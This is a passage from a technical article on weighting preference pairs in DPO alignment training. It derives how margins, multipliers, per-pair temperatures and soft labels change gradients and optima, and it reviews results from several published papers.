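# Weighting preference pairs in alignment training

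## Preference pairs and what the standard loss leaves out

After the first stages of training, developers usually train a language model on comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. The prompt and its two responses form a *preference pair*, in which the response marked as better is called *chosen* and the other *rejected*. Training on thousands of these pairs shifts the model towards the kind of response that gets chosen. This is one of the main techniques of alignment, the effort to make models behave as people want them to. Weighting the pairs means multiplying each one's contribution to training by a number, so that some pairs affect the model more than others. Whether this helps depends on what the model already learns from an unweighted pair.

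### How a pair gets its label

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference dataset as a plain list of triples, each containing an input, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. The responses come from the model or from human annotators.

Developers collect comparisons because judging a response is much easier than writing one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training. The rating scales vary. Some interfaces offer five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude had eight points and no tie, so annotators had to pick a side. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) reports that annotators for Llama 2 rated their preferred response as significantly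 better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

Many preference labels involve no human. In UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, language models rate the responses, and each pair consists of a high-rated response and a low-rated one. In mathematics, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one, and a short program can check whether a response followed an instruction to write in lowercase.

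Almost everyone then trains without the grades. Lambert notes that practitioners reduce each comparison to chosen and rejected before training and store any ratings separately. As a result, "significantly better" and "negligibly better / unsure" become the same kind of record. Stanford's *Conclusion* to a textbook on learning from human preferences observes that ratings carry information about amounts, which choices lack, but they bring calibration problems, since one rater's 4 may be another's 3.

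### From quality to probability

The usual link between quality and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), called its reward, and sets the probability that the first of two responses wins at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response is preferred half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Each label is a single random draw with this probability, so if two responses differ by 0.5, about 38 of every 100 labels will favor the worse one, even when every annotator is careful.

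The standard methods rely on this model even though it is a simplification. Lambert writes that the single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's culture, and that human preferences change over time, depend on framing and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

### The DPO loss and the weight already inside it

The older way to use preference pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two steps. Developers fit a reward model to the pairs, then train the language model to earn high reward without straying far from its starting point. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that their method, DPO, can replace both steps with a single loss on the pairs.

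Two models take part. The *policy* π_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ. The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen copy, usually from the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus β times a measure of its distance from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution:

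π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. With the policy in training put in place of π*, and y_c and y_r for the chosen and the rejected response, what remains is the *implicit reward gap*:

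Δ = β { log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] }.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(Δ) is the probability of the recorded label that the policy implies. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability,

L = −log σ(Δ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The coefficient β, the *temperature*, sets how strongly the method restrains departures from the reference model. To reach Δ = 2 with β = 0.5, the policy must multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e⁴, about 55, relative to the reference. With β = 0.1 the factor is e²⁰, so a small β lets the policy travel much further.

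The gradient, which determines the direction in which each training step moves the parameters, takes three lines to derive. Lambert works through the derivation in full in *Lecture 6* of the same course.

1. The slope of the loss in Δ is −σ′(Δ)/σ(Δ). Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), this equals −(1 − σ(Δ)), which is −σ(−Δ).
2. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of Δ is β [∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x)].
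3. Multiplying the two gives ∇L = −β σ(−Δ) [∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x)].

A training step goes against the gradient, so the bracket pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−Δ) in front sets how hard. (The appendix of the original paper has the sign inside σ reversed; the formula in the body is the right one.)

DPO therefore already weights its pairs by the factor σ(−Δ), which is the probability that the policy gives to the wrong outcome. This factor is 0.88 when Δ = −2, 0.5 when Δ = 0 and 0.12 when Δ = 2, so pairs that the policy orders wrongly get the most weight and those it orders correctly by a wide margin get little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the factor can cause the model to degenerate.

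The factor does not depend on how much better the chosen response is. Δ contains β and four log-probabilities, two from each model, but no judgement of quality. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the objective "uses the preference direction but not its strength". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, describe the same loss as a target that puts probability 1 on the chosen response and 0 on the rejected one, so it cannot represent a slight preference or a tie. Using a single β for all examples does not account for these differences either, since it amounts to assuming that every annotation is equally confident (*MixDPO*, 2026).

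The loss can still reflect the strength of a preference if the same pair is labelled repeatedly. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the loss as ordinary logistic prediction of the label, for which the ideal Δ is the log-odds of preference. Suppose a hundred annotators judge one pair and seventy prefer the first response. The average loss is then lowest at Δ = log(70/30), about 0.85, and training on that pair stops pushing the policy towards the first response once Δ reaches this value. But preference datasets, as Khorasani and colleagues note, often hold only one comparison per prompt. With one label, the pair's loss keeps falling as Δ grows and never reaches a minimum, although similar pairs with opposite labels may limit Δ to some extent.

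DPO is no longer the usual choice for frontier models. Lambert notes that recent open recipes use it, including Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which mixes it with another objective, but he calls it a path to a good model rather than the best one. He also thinks the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the base model and the data, which is relevant when judging gains reported for a new weighting scheme.

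### Three pairs with the same label

Three invented pairs make the omission concrete.

- **The off-topic pair.** A user asks how long to boil an egg. The chosen response gives the right time; the rejected one recounts the history of poultry farming.
- **The dosing pair.** A nurse asks for the dose of a drug that doctors prescribe in micrograms. The two responses are identical except that the chosen one reads "50 µg once a day" and the rejected one "50 mg once a day", a thousand times as much.
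- **The phrasing pair.** A customer asks about a delivery. One response is "Your parcel should arrive on Tuesday", the other "You should receive your parcel on Tuesday". The annotator had to choose and clicked the first.

Each of these appears in the dataset as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. At the first training step the policy is identical to the reference model, so Δ is zero for all three, and each has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and a built-in weight of one half. Their updates differ because the bracket in the gradient depends on the words of the two responses, not because a thousandfold overdose is worse than a slightly different sentence about a parcel.

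The weights later diverge, but only as the policy's own probabilities change. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that minimising the DPO loss is the same as raising the policy's probability for the label as far as possible above one-half, the probability that two equally good responses would give. The responses in the phrasing pair are equally good, so one-half is the correct probability, and every reduction in the pair's loss moves the policy further from it.

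### Five meanings of a subtle difference

"Subtle" can mean at least five different things when it is used to distinguish the dosing and phrasing pairs from the off-topic pair. The responses may differ in only a few words. They may differ little in quality, which is low *preference strength*. The policy may not yet separate the responses, which is low *model separation* and means Δ is near zero or negative. Annotators may be unsure, which lowers *label reliability*, the chance that the recorded winner really is the better response. Or the difference may have small consequences for whoever acts on the answer.

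| | Off-topic pair | Dosing pair | Phrasing pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ | Nearly all | One unit | A few |
| Difference in quality | Large | Large | None |
| Model separation | Probably grows fast | Depends on what the model knows about the drug | Could settle anywhere |
| Annotators | Sure | Sure, if they notice the unit | Guessing |
| Consequences | An overcooked egg | A possible poisoning | None |

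The two responses in the dosing pair differ only slightly in wording but much more in quality and consequences. Conversely, two essays can share no sentence and be equally good. A large difference in quality need not have serious consequences either, since a wrong answer in a pub quiz is a clear failure but harms nobody.

Quality and annotator doubt are harder to separate, because in the Bradley–Terry model a small reward gap itself makes people more likely to disagree. Khorasani and colleagues weaken this link by dividing the gap by a noise scale that varies from prompt to prompt, so that an unclear prompt makes annotators less consistent whatever the quality of the responses. But the choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of gap to noise scale. A gap of 1 with a scale of 1 and a gap of 3 with a scale of 3 both give a 73% chance of the same choice, so no number of votes on a single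 pair can show whether the responses were close in quality or the prompt was unclear.

Unlike the other four, model separation describes a policy at one point in training. Another model may separate the same pair immediately.

Research papers often use "difficulty" for all of these meanings without distinguishing them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a pair's difficulty by the gap between the ratings of its two responses, and mentions the DPO loss and the distance between the responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) as alternative measures. These measures stand in for preference strength, model separation and textual difference respectively. If a careful rater scored the dosing pair, it would be easy by the first measure but probably hard by the last, because its two responses are worded almost identically.

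### More weight or less

Should a pair with a small difference get more weight because it is hard, or less because it may be noise?

The argument for giving more weight to pairs like the dosing pair starts from the loss, which already concentrates on whatever the policy gets wrong. A model soon learns not to answer a question about eggs with a history of poultry, but it still has to learn what these pairs teach.

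The argument for giving close pairs less weight is that their labels are unreliable. At a reward gap of 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 45% of labels name the worse response, so extra weight on such pairs mostly trains the policy on random choices by annotators. DPO's built-in factor makes this worse, because a mistaken label keeps its high weight as long as the policy disagrees with it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the agreement between policy and annotator as m = tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the policy's implicit reward for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. When the policy confidently contradicts the label, m approaches −1. DPO's factor equals (1 − m)/2, so DPO gives the most weight to the pairs with the strongest disagreement, whether the policy or the annotator is mistaken.

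Pang and colleagues offer some evidence for giving less weight to pairs with small rating gaps. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained a LLaMA-3-8B model on each sample with DPO. The smaller the gap, the lower the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model acts as judge. But pairs with small gaps still improved the model when the researchers used the chosen responses for SFT instead. The split also relied on ratings by language models. A dosing pair whose error the rater missed would land in the same group as the phrasing pair, and a group average cannot show which of them lowered the win rate.

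The choice affects a great deal of data. About half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs have a rating gap below one point.

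## Five ways to put a weight into the loss

A preference pair's weight can multiply its loss, reduce Δ by a fixed amount, multiply Δ, replace the certain label, or set how often training uses the pair. These options affect training differently. For example, multiplying the loss by 3 triples the pair's effect throughout training, while multiplying Δ by 3 triples it at the start and almost removes it later.

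All five methods can change the size of a pair's update, but not which parameters it moves or in what proportion. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives this for a simplified policy whose departure from the reference model is linear in a set of features. Each training step on a pair is then the difference between the two responses' features multiplied by a single number, and a weight changes only that number. It can make the model learn more from the dosing pair, but it cannot direct the learning to the unit that matters.

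### The losses and their gradients

The gradient of Δ is the same in all five cases, so we need only compare how steeply each loss falls as Δ grows. We call this rate the pair's *push*. For plain DPO, the push is σ(−Δ), the built-in weight.

The simplest scheme multiplies the loss by a pair weight w:

L = −w log σ(Δ), with push w σ(−Δ).

Only the relative weights of the pairs matter much, because the usual optimizer, Adam, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Tripling the loss of every pair therefore changes almost nothing.

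Another scheme subtracts a margin γ from Δ:

L = −log σ(Δ − γ), with push σ(γ − Δ).

Adding a margin γ to DPO moves the point where the push falls to one half from Δ = 0 to Δ = γ. The push never exceeds 1, however large the margin. In ODPO, Amini and colleagues set γ according to how much better the chosen response scored. They derive the formula by adding random noise to the implicit reward of each response. The probability that the chosen response's noisy reward is higher than the rejected one's is then σ(Δ), and the probability that it is higher by more than γ is σ(Δ − γ).

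A per-pair temperature replaces β by kβ for one pair, which multiplies its Δ by k:

L = −log σ(kΔ), with push k σ(−kΔ).

The factor k appears in the push both outside σ, where it makes the push larger, and inside σ, where it makes the push shrink sooner as Δ grows.

A soft label q replaces the certain label with a target probability:

L = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ), with push q − σ(Δ).

The first term contributes qσ(−Δ) to the push and the second subtracts (1 − q)σ(Δ), which leaves q − σ(Δ). The push reaches zero when the policy's probability equals the target. Beyond that point it is negative and reduces Δ. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) computes q from the difference between the two responses' ratings.

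The remaining option leaves the loss alone and draws the pair n times as often. Over a full pass through the data, its total push is about nσ(−Δ), as with a multiplier of n. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, use the same equivalence for classifiers, treating a whole-number weight as repeating the example that many times. In practice the two methods differ slightly, because each copy raises Δ a little and the next copy pushes slightly less, while a single step with weight n applies the whole push at the old Δ. Sampling can also drop a pair altogether, so that the model learns nothing from it.

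### The same number at different stages of training

The table gives the push at four values of Δ. A negative Δ means the policy still favors the rejected response, relative to the reference model.

| | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Multiplier 3, or three copies | 2.64 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Margin 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
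| Temperature 3 (k = 3) | 2.99 | 1.50 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| Soft label 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

In the Δ = 2 column, for example, plain DPO gives σ(−2) = 0.119, and the multiplier triples this to 0.358. The margin gives σ(3 − 2) = σ(1) = 0.731. The temperature gives 3σ(−6) = 3 × 0.0025 = 0.007, and the soft label gives 0.95 − σ(2) = 0.95 − 0.881 = 0.069.

Every pair starts at Δ = 0, where a multiplier of 3 and a temperature of 3 have exactly the same effect. By Δ = 2, the gradient with the multiplier is about 48 times as large as with the temperature. A high temperature therefore makes the policy learn a pair's order quickly, then has little further effect. A margin of 3 keeps the gradient large for longer. The gradient starts at less than twice that of plain DPO, but is six times as large at Δ = 2 and fifteen times as large at Δ = 4. That would suit the dosing pair, where a policy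 that prefers the right dose with a probability of 88% has not learned enough. On the phrasing pair, a margin would keep training the policy to match an annotator's arbitrary choice.

The column for Δ = −2 matters for wrong labels, because the policy may keep ranking those pairs against the label for a long time. A multiplier or a temperature of 3 makes the gradient from such a label about three times as large. A margin of 3 adds only about an eighth, because the gradient weight in plain DPO is already 0.88 and the maximum is 1. The soft label slightly reduces the gradient.

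Differences in the push need not become differences in the trained model. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, took several variants of DPO apart and added their components to plain DPO one at a time. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs, or passes through the data, on pairs that a reward model had labelled, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two judge models. Three of the components correspond to ways of weighting:

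- A margin of the same size for every pair lowered the win rate by 0.7 percentage points on average, and performance kept falling as the margin grew.
- A scaling factor for each pair, computed from how uncertain the reference model was about the text, raised it by 0.2 points.
- Rejection sampling, which filters candidate responses by reward rank before forming pairs from them, raised it by 0.1 points.

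The main judge's win rates have standard errors of 0.8 to 1.5 points, so none of these differences is clearly different from zero. The scaling factor helped more when it was added last to a recipe that already included length normalization and a modified reference policy. There it raised the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, from 48.5% to 51.7%. The margin's poor result is not surprising, because the margin is the same for every pair and so carries no information about which pairs deserve more attention.

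When a loss contains both a margin and a temperature, the order in which they are applied matters as well. Khorasani and colleagues divide by a noise scale s, which corresponds to k = 1/s. If the loss uses Δ/s − γ, the policy must raise Δ above γs to clear the margin, so an unclear prompt with a large s needs a wider gap. If it uses (Δ − γ)/s, the threshold stays at γ and s only changes how sharply the push varies around it. With s = 2 and γ = 1, the thresholds are 2 and 1, respectively. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, subtracting the margin first did better on both sets of prompts, winning 59% and 56% of comparisons against plain DPO, while dividing first won 55% and 53%. With a 1-billion-parameter model, each order did better on one set.

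### Where the push stops

The table describes how fast a pair moves the policy. The point where the policy would settle depends on the labels favoring each response. Working out that point requires names for the two responses that don't depend on the label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* orders them by an arbitrary rule, such as hashing the texts. If the responses are called A and B, and Δ_AB is the implicit reward gap of A over B, then a label for A gives Δ = Δ_AB and a label for B gives Δ = −Δ_AB.

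Suppose a share p of annotators prefers A. Training balances when the total push towards A equals the total push towards B. For plain DPO this means

p σ(−Δ_AB) = (1 − p) σ(Δ_AB).

Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the solution is log [p/(1 − p)], or logit(p), the log-odds already given for plain DPO. The other schemes each change this balance differently.

1. A multiplier that is the same whichever response wins appears on both sides and cancels. The optimum stays at logit(p). The same holds for extra copies, as long as labels for A and for B get equally many.
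2. A temperature puts kΔ_AB where Δ_AB stood, so the optimum becomes logit(p)/k.
3. A soft label that gives the recorded winner probability q, whoever wins, has an average target for A of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The optimum is the logit of that average.
4. A margin for every label changes the condition to p σ(γ − Δ_AB) = (1 − p) σ(γ + Δ_AB). This is a quadratic equation in e^(Δ_AB), and its solution lies further from zero than logit(p) unless opinion is evenly split.

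| | Best Δ_AB in general | If 70% prefer A | If 51% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | logit(p) | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Multiplier 3, or three copies | logit(p) | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Margin 3 | Root of the quadratic | 3.29 | 0.41 |
| Temperature 3 | logit(p)/3 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Soft label 0.95 | logit(0.05 + 0.9p) | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The margin has its largest relative effect where opinion is almost evenly split. When only 51% prefer one response, the policy should favor it only slightly, but a margin of 3 makes the optimal gap between the two responses ten times as wide.

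Raising the temperature β to emphasise a pair should speed up early learning but reduce the final separation. A pair with k = 3 moves the policy fastest at the start, yet ends with a third of the gap it would have at k = 1, because β restrains the policy and tripling it for one pair tightens the restraint on that pair.

The soft label hardly moves the optimum when annotators already disagree. It matters most when a pair has a single label, because it caps the gap at logit(0.95), about 2.94, while the other losses set no limit. If q comes from ratings and does not depend on the vote, as in the method of Kim and colleagues, the optimal gap is logit(q) regardless of the share of annotators who agree.

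If a multiplier does not move the optimum, it can only matter when the policy misses the optimum for some pairs, for example because its capacity is limited. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a short answer to one prompt and 30% prefer a short answer to another, and a small policy cannot distinguish the two prompts, so it has to use one gap for both. With equal weights, the combined share is 50% and the best gap is zero. If the first prompt has weight 3, the combined share is (3 × 0.7 + 0.3)/4 = 60%, and the best gap is 0.41 in favor of short answers. A policy that can distinguish the prompts would reach gaps of 0.85 and −0.85 under either weighting.

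Limited data has a similar effect. When each prompt has one label, the policy can estimate the share p only by generalising across similar prompts, and the weights determine which labels dominate that estimate. Regularization, a penalty on large changes to the parameters, forces a trade-off between pairs, and the heavier pairs get closer to their optimum. If training stops early, the heavier pairs will have moved further toward it.

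### When the weight depends on who won

The multiplier cancels only if labels for A and labels for B carry the same weight. Preference strength usually breaks this condition, because the people who prefer A and the people who prefer B need not feel equally strongly. With weight w_A on labels for A and w_B on labels for B, the balance becomes

w_A p σ(−Δ_AB) = w_B (1 − p) σ(Δ_AB), so Δ_AB = logit(p) + log(w_A/w_B).

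Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A, with weight 1, and 40% strongly prefer B, with weight 3. Plain DPO would give A a probability of 60%. The weighted loss gives A odds of (0.6 × 1)/(0.4 × 3) = 0.5, or a probability of one third. The policy learns to favor B even though most annotators prefer A. With a 60/40 split, this happens whenever B's weight is more than 1.5 times A's.

Weighting pairs by strength of preference can let a minority outweigh the majority. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. Suppose annotators compare two replies to someone whose father has just died. 60% slightly prefer A because it is shorter, while the other 40% find A cold and strongly prefer B. A plain vote ignores intensity and chooses A. If slight preferences have a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, B wins, since 0.4 × 3 exceeds 0.6 × 1. B is the right choice if developers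 want to maximise total satisfaction.

If the aim is instead to predict which response people would choose, the result is distorted, and σ(Δ_AB) no longer estimates the share who prefer A. The result is also distorted if the weights do not measure intensity on a common scale. Some annotators click "much better" whenever they have any preference, and a 40% minority of such annotators could outvote a more restrained majority that cares just as much. Automatic ratings can distort the result more subtly. If a scoring model exaggerates the lead of long responses, every win for a long response gets extra weight, and the policy learns to write at length even where most labels favor brevity. In a dataset with one label per prompt, this reversal is not visible in any single pair, because the opposing labels belong to different but similar prompts.

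Some methods shift the optimum deliberately. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) starts from a reward model's estimate of the reward gap h for a pair, and chooses weights so that the policy's best gap becomes c·h, where c depends on the size of h. The formula above gives the required ratio of weights as e^((c − 1)h). To double a gap of 1, labels for the better response must weigh about 2.7 times as much as labels for the worse one. Other methods may shift the optimum unintentionally. Δ changes sign when the label flips, so a weight computed from Δ will generally differ between the two possible labels. If it is larger for labels that match the policy's current ranking of the responses, it will push the policy further towards that ranking.

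The other methods can also encode intensity, but they do not give the minority the same power. With margins of 1 and 3 instead of weights of 1 and 3, A keeps its lead, with a best gap of about 0.4, because the push from a margin is limited. At Δ_AB = 0, the 40% push towards B with a force of at most 0.4, however large their margin, while the 60% push towards A with a force of 0.6 × σ(1) = 0.44. A strong minority can prevail only if the majority's margin is below log 2, about 0.69. Per-label temperatures of 1 and 3 do reverse the order, with a best gap of about −0.3.

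### Whether weights survive long training

Large neural networks can often fit every example in their training data, so it is unclear whether multipliers affect them at all. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training classifiers to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images for 1,000 epochs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. By the end, that number no longer followed the weights. For each weighting, they trained networks from nine random starts and combined their answers by vote. On an average test image, 82% of the weightings gave the same answer. Networks that differed only in their random start agreed at a similar rate, 78%.

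The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, and even when they flipped 5% of the labels in each image class. No two training images were identical, so no image had conflicting labels, and the network could memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones. A large model can do the same with a preference dataset that has a single comparison per prompt.

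The shape of the loss explains this. When Δ is large, −log σ(Δ) is close to e^(−Δ). Multiplying by w gives w·e^(−Δ), which equals e^(−(Δ − log w)). A weight of 3 therefore acts like a margin of log 3, about 1.1, and a weight of 256 acts like a margin of only 5.5. If training continues indefinitely and every gap keeps growing, these fixed margins become negligible compared with the gaps.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave the effect a formal basis. For a linear classifier and data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the weights. Giving an example a weight of three is like including three copies of it, and because the copies all lie at the same point, the boundary with the widest gap stays the same.

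Margins fade too, because once Δ is large, a margin of 3 acts like a multiplier of e³, about 20. Wang and colleagues point out that additive corrections stop working for this reason unless training includes regularization or ends early, while multiplicative corrections keep their effect. A per-pair temperature is a multiplicative correction. With k = 3, a pair reaches the same tiny loss as its neighbours at a third of their gap, and that ratio persists as the gaps grow. A soft label also keeps its effect, because it gives each pair a finite target.

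Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of a multiplier's effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They disliked relying on the penalty because the effective weight then depends on a setting unrelated to the reason for weighting. When they instead deleted part of one class, the network favored the other class, and reweighting the loss did not restore the balance. In long training, deleting pairs is therefore not equivalent to down-weighting them, although repeating a pair is equivalent to multiplying its loss.

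Wang and colleagues used a loss that falls as a power of the gap instead of exponentially, so the weights continue to influence the final classifier. On image datasets, it beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. The change would have a drawback for preference pairs, because DPO relies on the logistic form to interpret σ(Δ) as the probability of a choice.

Later work confirmed that the effect of weights fades and showed what they do before then. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighting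 changes when the network learns each distinction but not the end point. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weights affect large models less than small ones. It studies models with too few parameters to fit all their data, where weights continue to have an effect.

Preference training usually runs for far fewer epochs than it took for the effect of weights to fade in these experiments. BERT's answers depended on the weights for more than 100 epochs, but people normally fine-tune it for three or four. Zhao and colleagues trained DPO for one epoch and for three, and the length-controlled win rate was 38.0% after one and 43.7% after three, partly because of further tuning. Multipliers and margins probably still have much of their early effect after so few epochs. But if a multiplier mainly makes some pairs train faster, its benefit depends on when training stops, and a weighted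 run that beats plain DPO after one epoch may have no advantage after three. The studies of fading all used classifiers, so they do not establish how many epochs it would take in DPO.

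## Weights from how strongly a response was preferred

The most direct source for a pair's weight is a judgement of how much better the chosen response is. Some methods get this judgement as a number, d, from people or a scoring model, and convert it into a margin, a soft label or a multiplier. These methods can easily separate the off-topic pair from the phrasing pair. How they treat the dosing pair depends on which person or model supplied d and what that rater detected.

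### Where strength scores come from

Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets grade how much better the preferred response is, on a three-point scale from slightly better to much better. The grades are ordered, but the gaps between them have no fixed size. Khorasani and colleagues use the grades 1, 2 and 3 directly as margins, which assumes that the gap between 1 and 2 is the same as the gap between 2 and 3.

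They also tested whether the grades carry information. For each pair in part of HelpSteer3, they set one annotator aside and, if all the others preferred the same response, checked whether that annotator did too. This happened 96% of the time when the others' average grade was 1.5 or lower, and every time when it was higher, so stronger grades go with more reproducible choices. Agreement was higher than the Bradley–Terry model predicts if the grades are treated as reward gaps, since a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of the same choice. Part of the difference arises because the test leaves out pairs on which the other annotators disagreed.

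A reward model gives a finer number, the gap between its scores for the two responses. Developers usually train reward models on the same win-or-lose labels that DPO uses, so a large gap means that one response wins consistently, not that it is much better. If 99 of 100 people prefer a sentence without a typo to the same sentence with one, the ideal gap is log 99, or about 4.6. If a disagreement about substance splits people 80 to 20, the ideal gap is only about 1.4. Reward models can also pick up biases from their training data, such as scoring longer answers higher.

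Language models that grade responses, as in UltraFeedback, are cheap enough to use on every pair. Their scores are often coarse, so many pairs tie or differ by a single point. A judge model that assesses overall quality can also miss one wrong unit in an otherwise fluent answer.

Annotators can avoid giving scores by comparing two preference pairs and deciding which preference is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* because people find it hard to give reliable scores. These comparisons need no common scale, but they can be awkward to make when the pairs differ in kind. For example, one pair might contrast a right dose with a wrong one, while the other contrasts a cooking time with a history of poultry farming.

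### Turning a score difference into a margin

In ODPO, Amini and colleagues usually set the margin to γ = α log d, where α is a constant, 1 in most of their experiments. They describe the margin as a lead that the chosen response must reach, but it is negative when d is below 1. With α = 1, the push at the start of training is σ(log d) = d/(1 + d). This is 0.67 for d = 2, 0.50 for d = 1 (the same as in plain DPO), and 0.09 for d = 0.1.

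In ODPO's first experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews. A classifier scored each review from 0 to 2, with negative reviews at 0.5 or below and positive ones at 1.5 or above. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore differ by at most 0.5, which gives a margin of at most log 0.5, or −0.69. The largest possible difference, 2, gives a margin of log 2, or 0.69. In this setting, ODPO worked mainly by reducing the influence of close pairs rather than by requiring a wide lead on clear ones.

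To test ODPO, Amini and colleagues trained models with many values of β and picked out the results that no other result beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the reference model. With 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, all of these came from ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% did. When they trained GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were closer.

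ODPO also beat DPO when the margin was d itself instead of its logarithm, but the policy had to move further from the reference model. It reached a sentiment score of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of around 1, whereas with the logarithm it reached that score at 0.4. This is likely because d gives even near-ties a positive margin, so the policy keeps moving to satisfy pairs that provide little useful training signal.

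Only one of the ODPO experiments used human grades. People had rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the summaries that the two trained models wrote for 100 posts, at five levels of sampling randomness. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. The standard error with 100 posts is about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above half.

### The same grades as soft labels or multipliers

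Kim and colleagues' method, MMPO, turns d into a target probability q = σ(c·d), where c is a constant. They reported that it scored higher than standard training on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and on RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks known pairs correctly. They also found less overfitting, which is expected because the loss gives every pair a finite target.

How much a soft label reflects strength depends on c. When Khorasani and colleagues applied MMPO to HelpSteer3, they tried four values of c from 0.3 to 2.2, and the largest did best. With c = 2.2, grades of 1, 2 and 3 become targets of 0.900, 0.988 and 0.999. When the gap Δ is 0, the push is the target minus one half, so the three grades begin with pushes of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.50. The grades only make a large difference once the gaps grow towards the values that match these targets, which are 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6. The best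 of the four values was therefore the one that gives strength the least influence and is closest to plain DPO.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared margins with multipliers using the same human grades. The main comparison was between reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. If d is the human grade of how strongly a response was preferred and g is the reward gap the model assigns to the pair, the margin version uses −log σ(g − d) and the multiplier version uses −d log σ(g). The multiplier version produced the better reward model.

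A difference in units may explain this result. A margin of 3 corresponds to odds of e³, about 20 to 1, but an annotator who clicks "much better" has no such odds in mind. With a multiplier of 3, the only assumption is that the pair deserves three times as much weight as one with a grade of 1. In DPO, β makes the problem worse. With β = 0.05, meeting a margin of 3 requires the policy to raise the chosen response's odds over the rejected one by a factor of e⁶⁰ relative to the reference model.

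### Large updates for negligible differences

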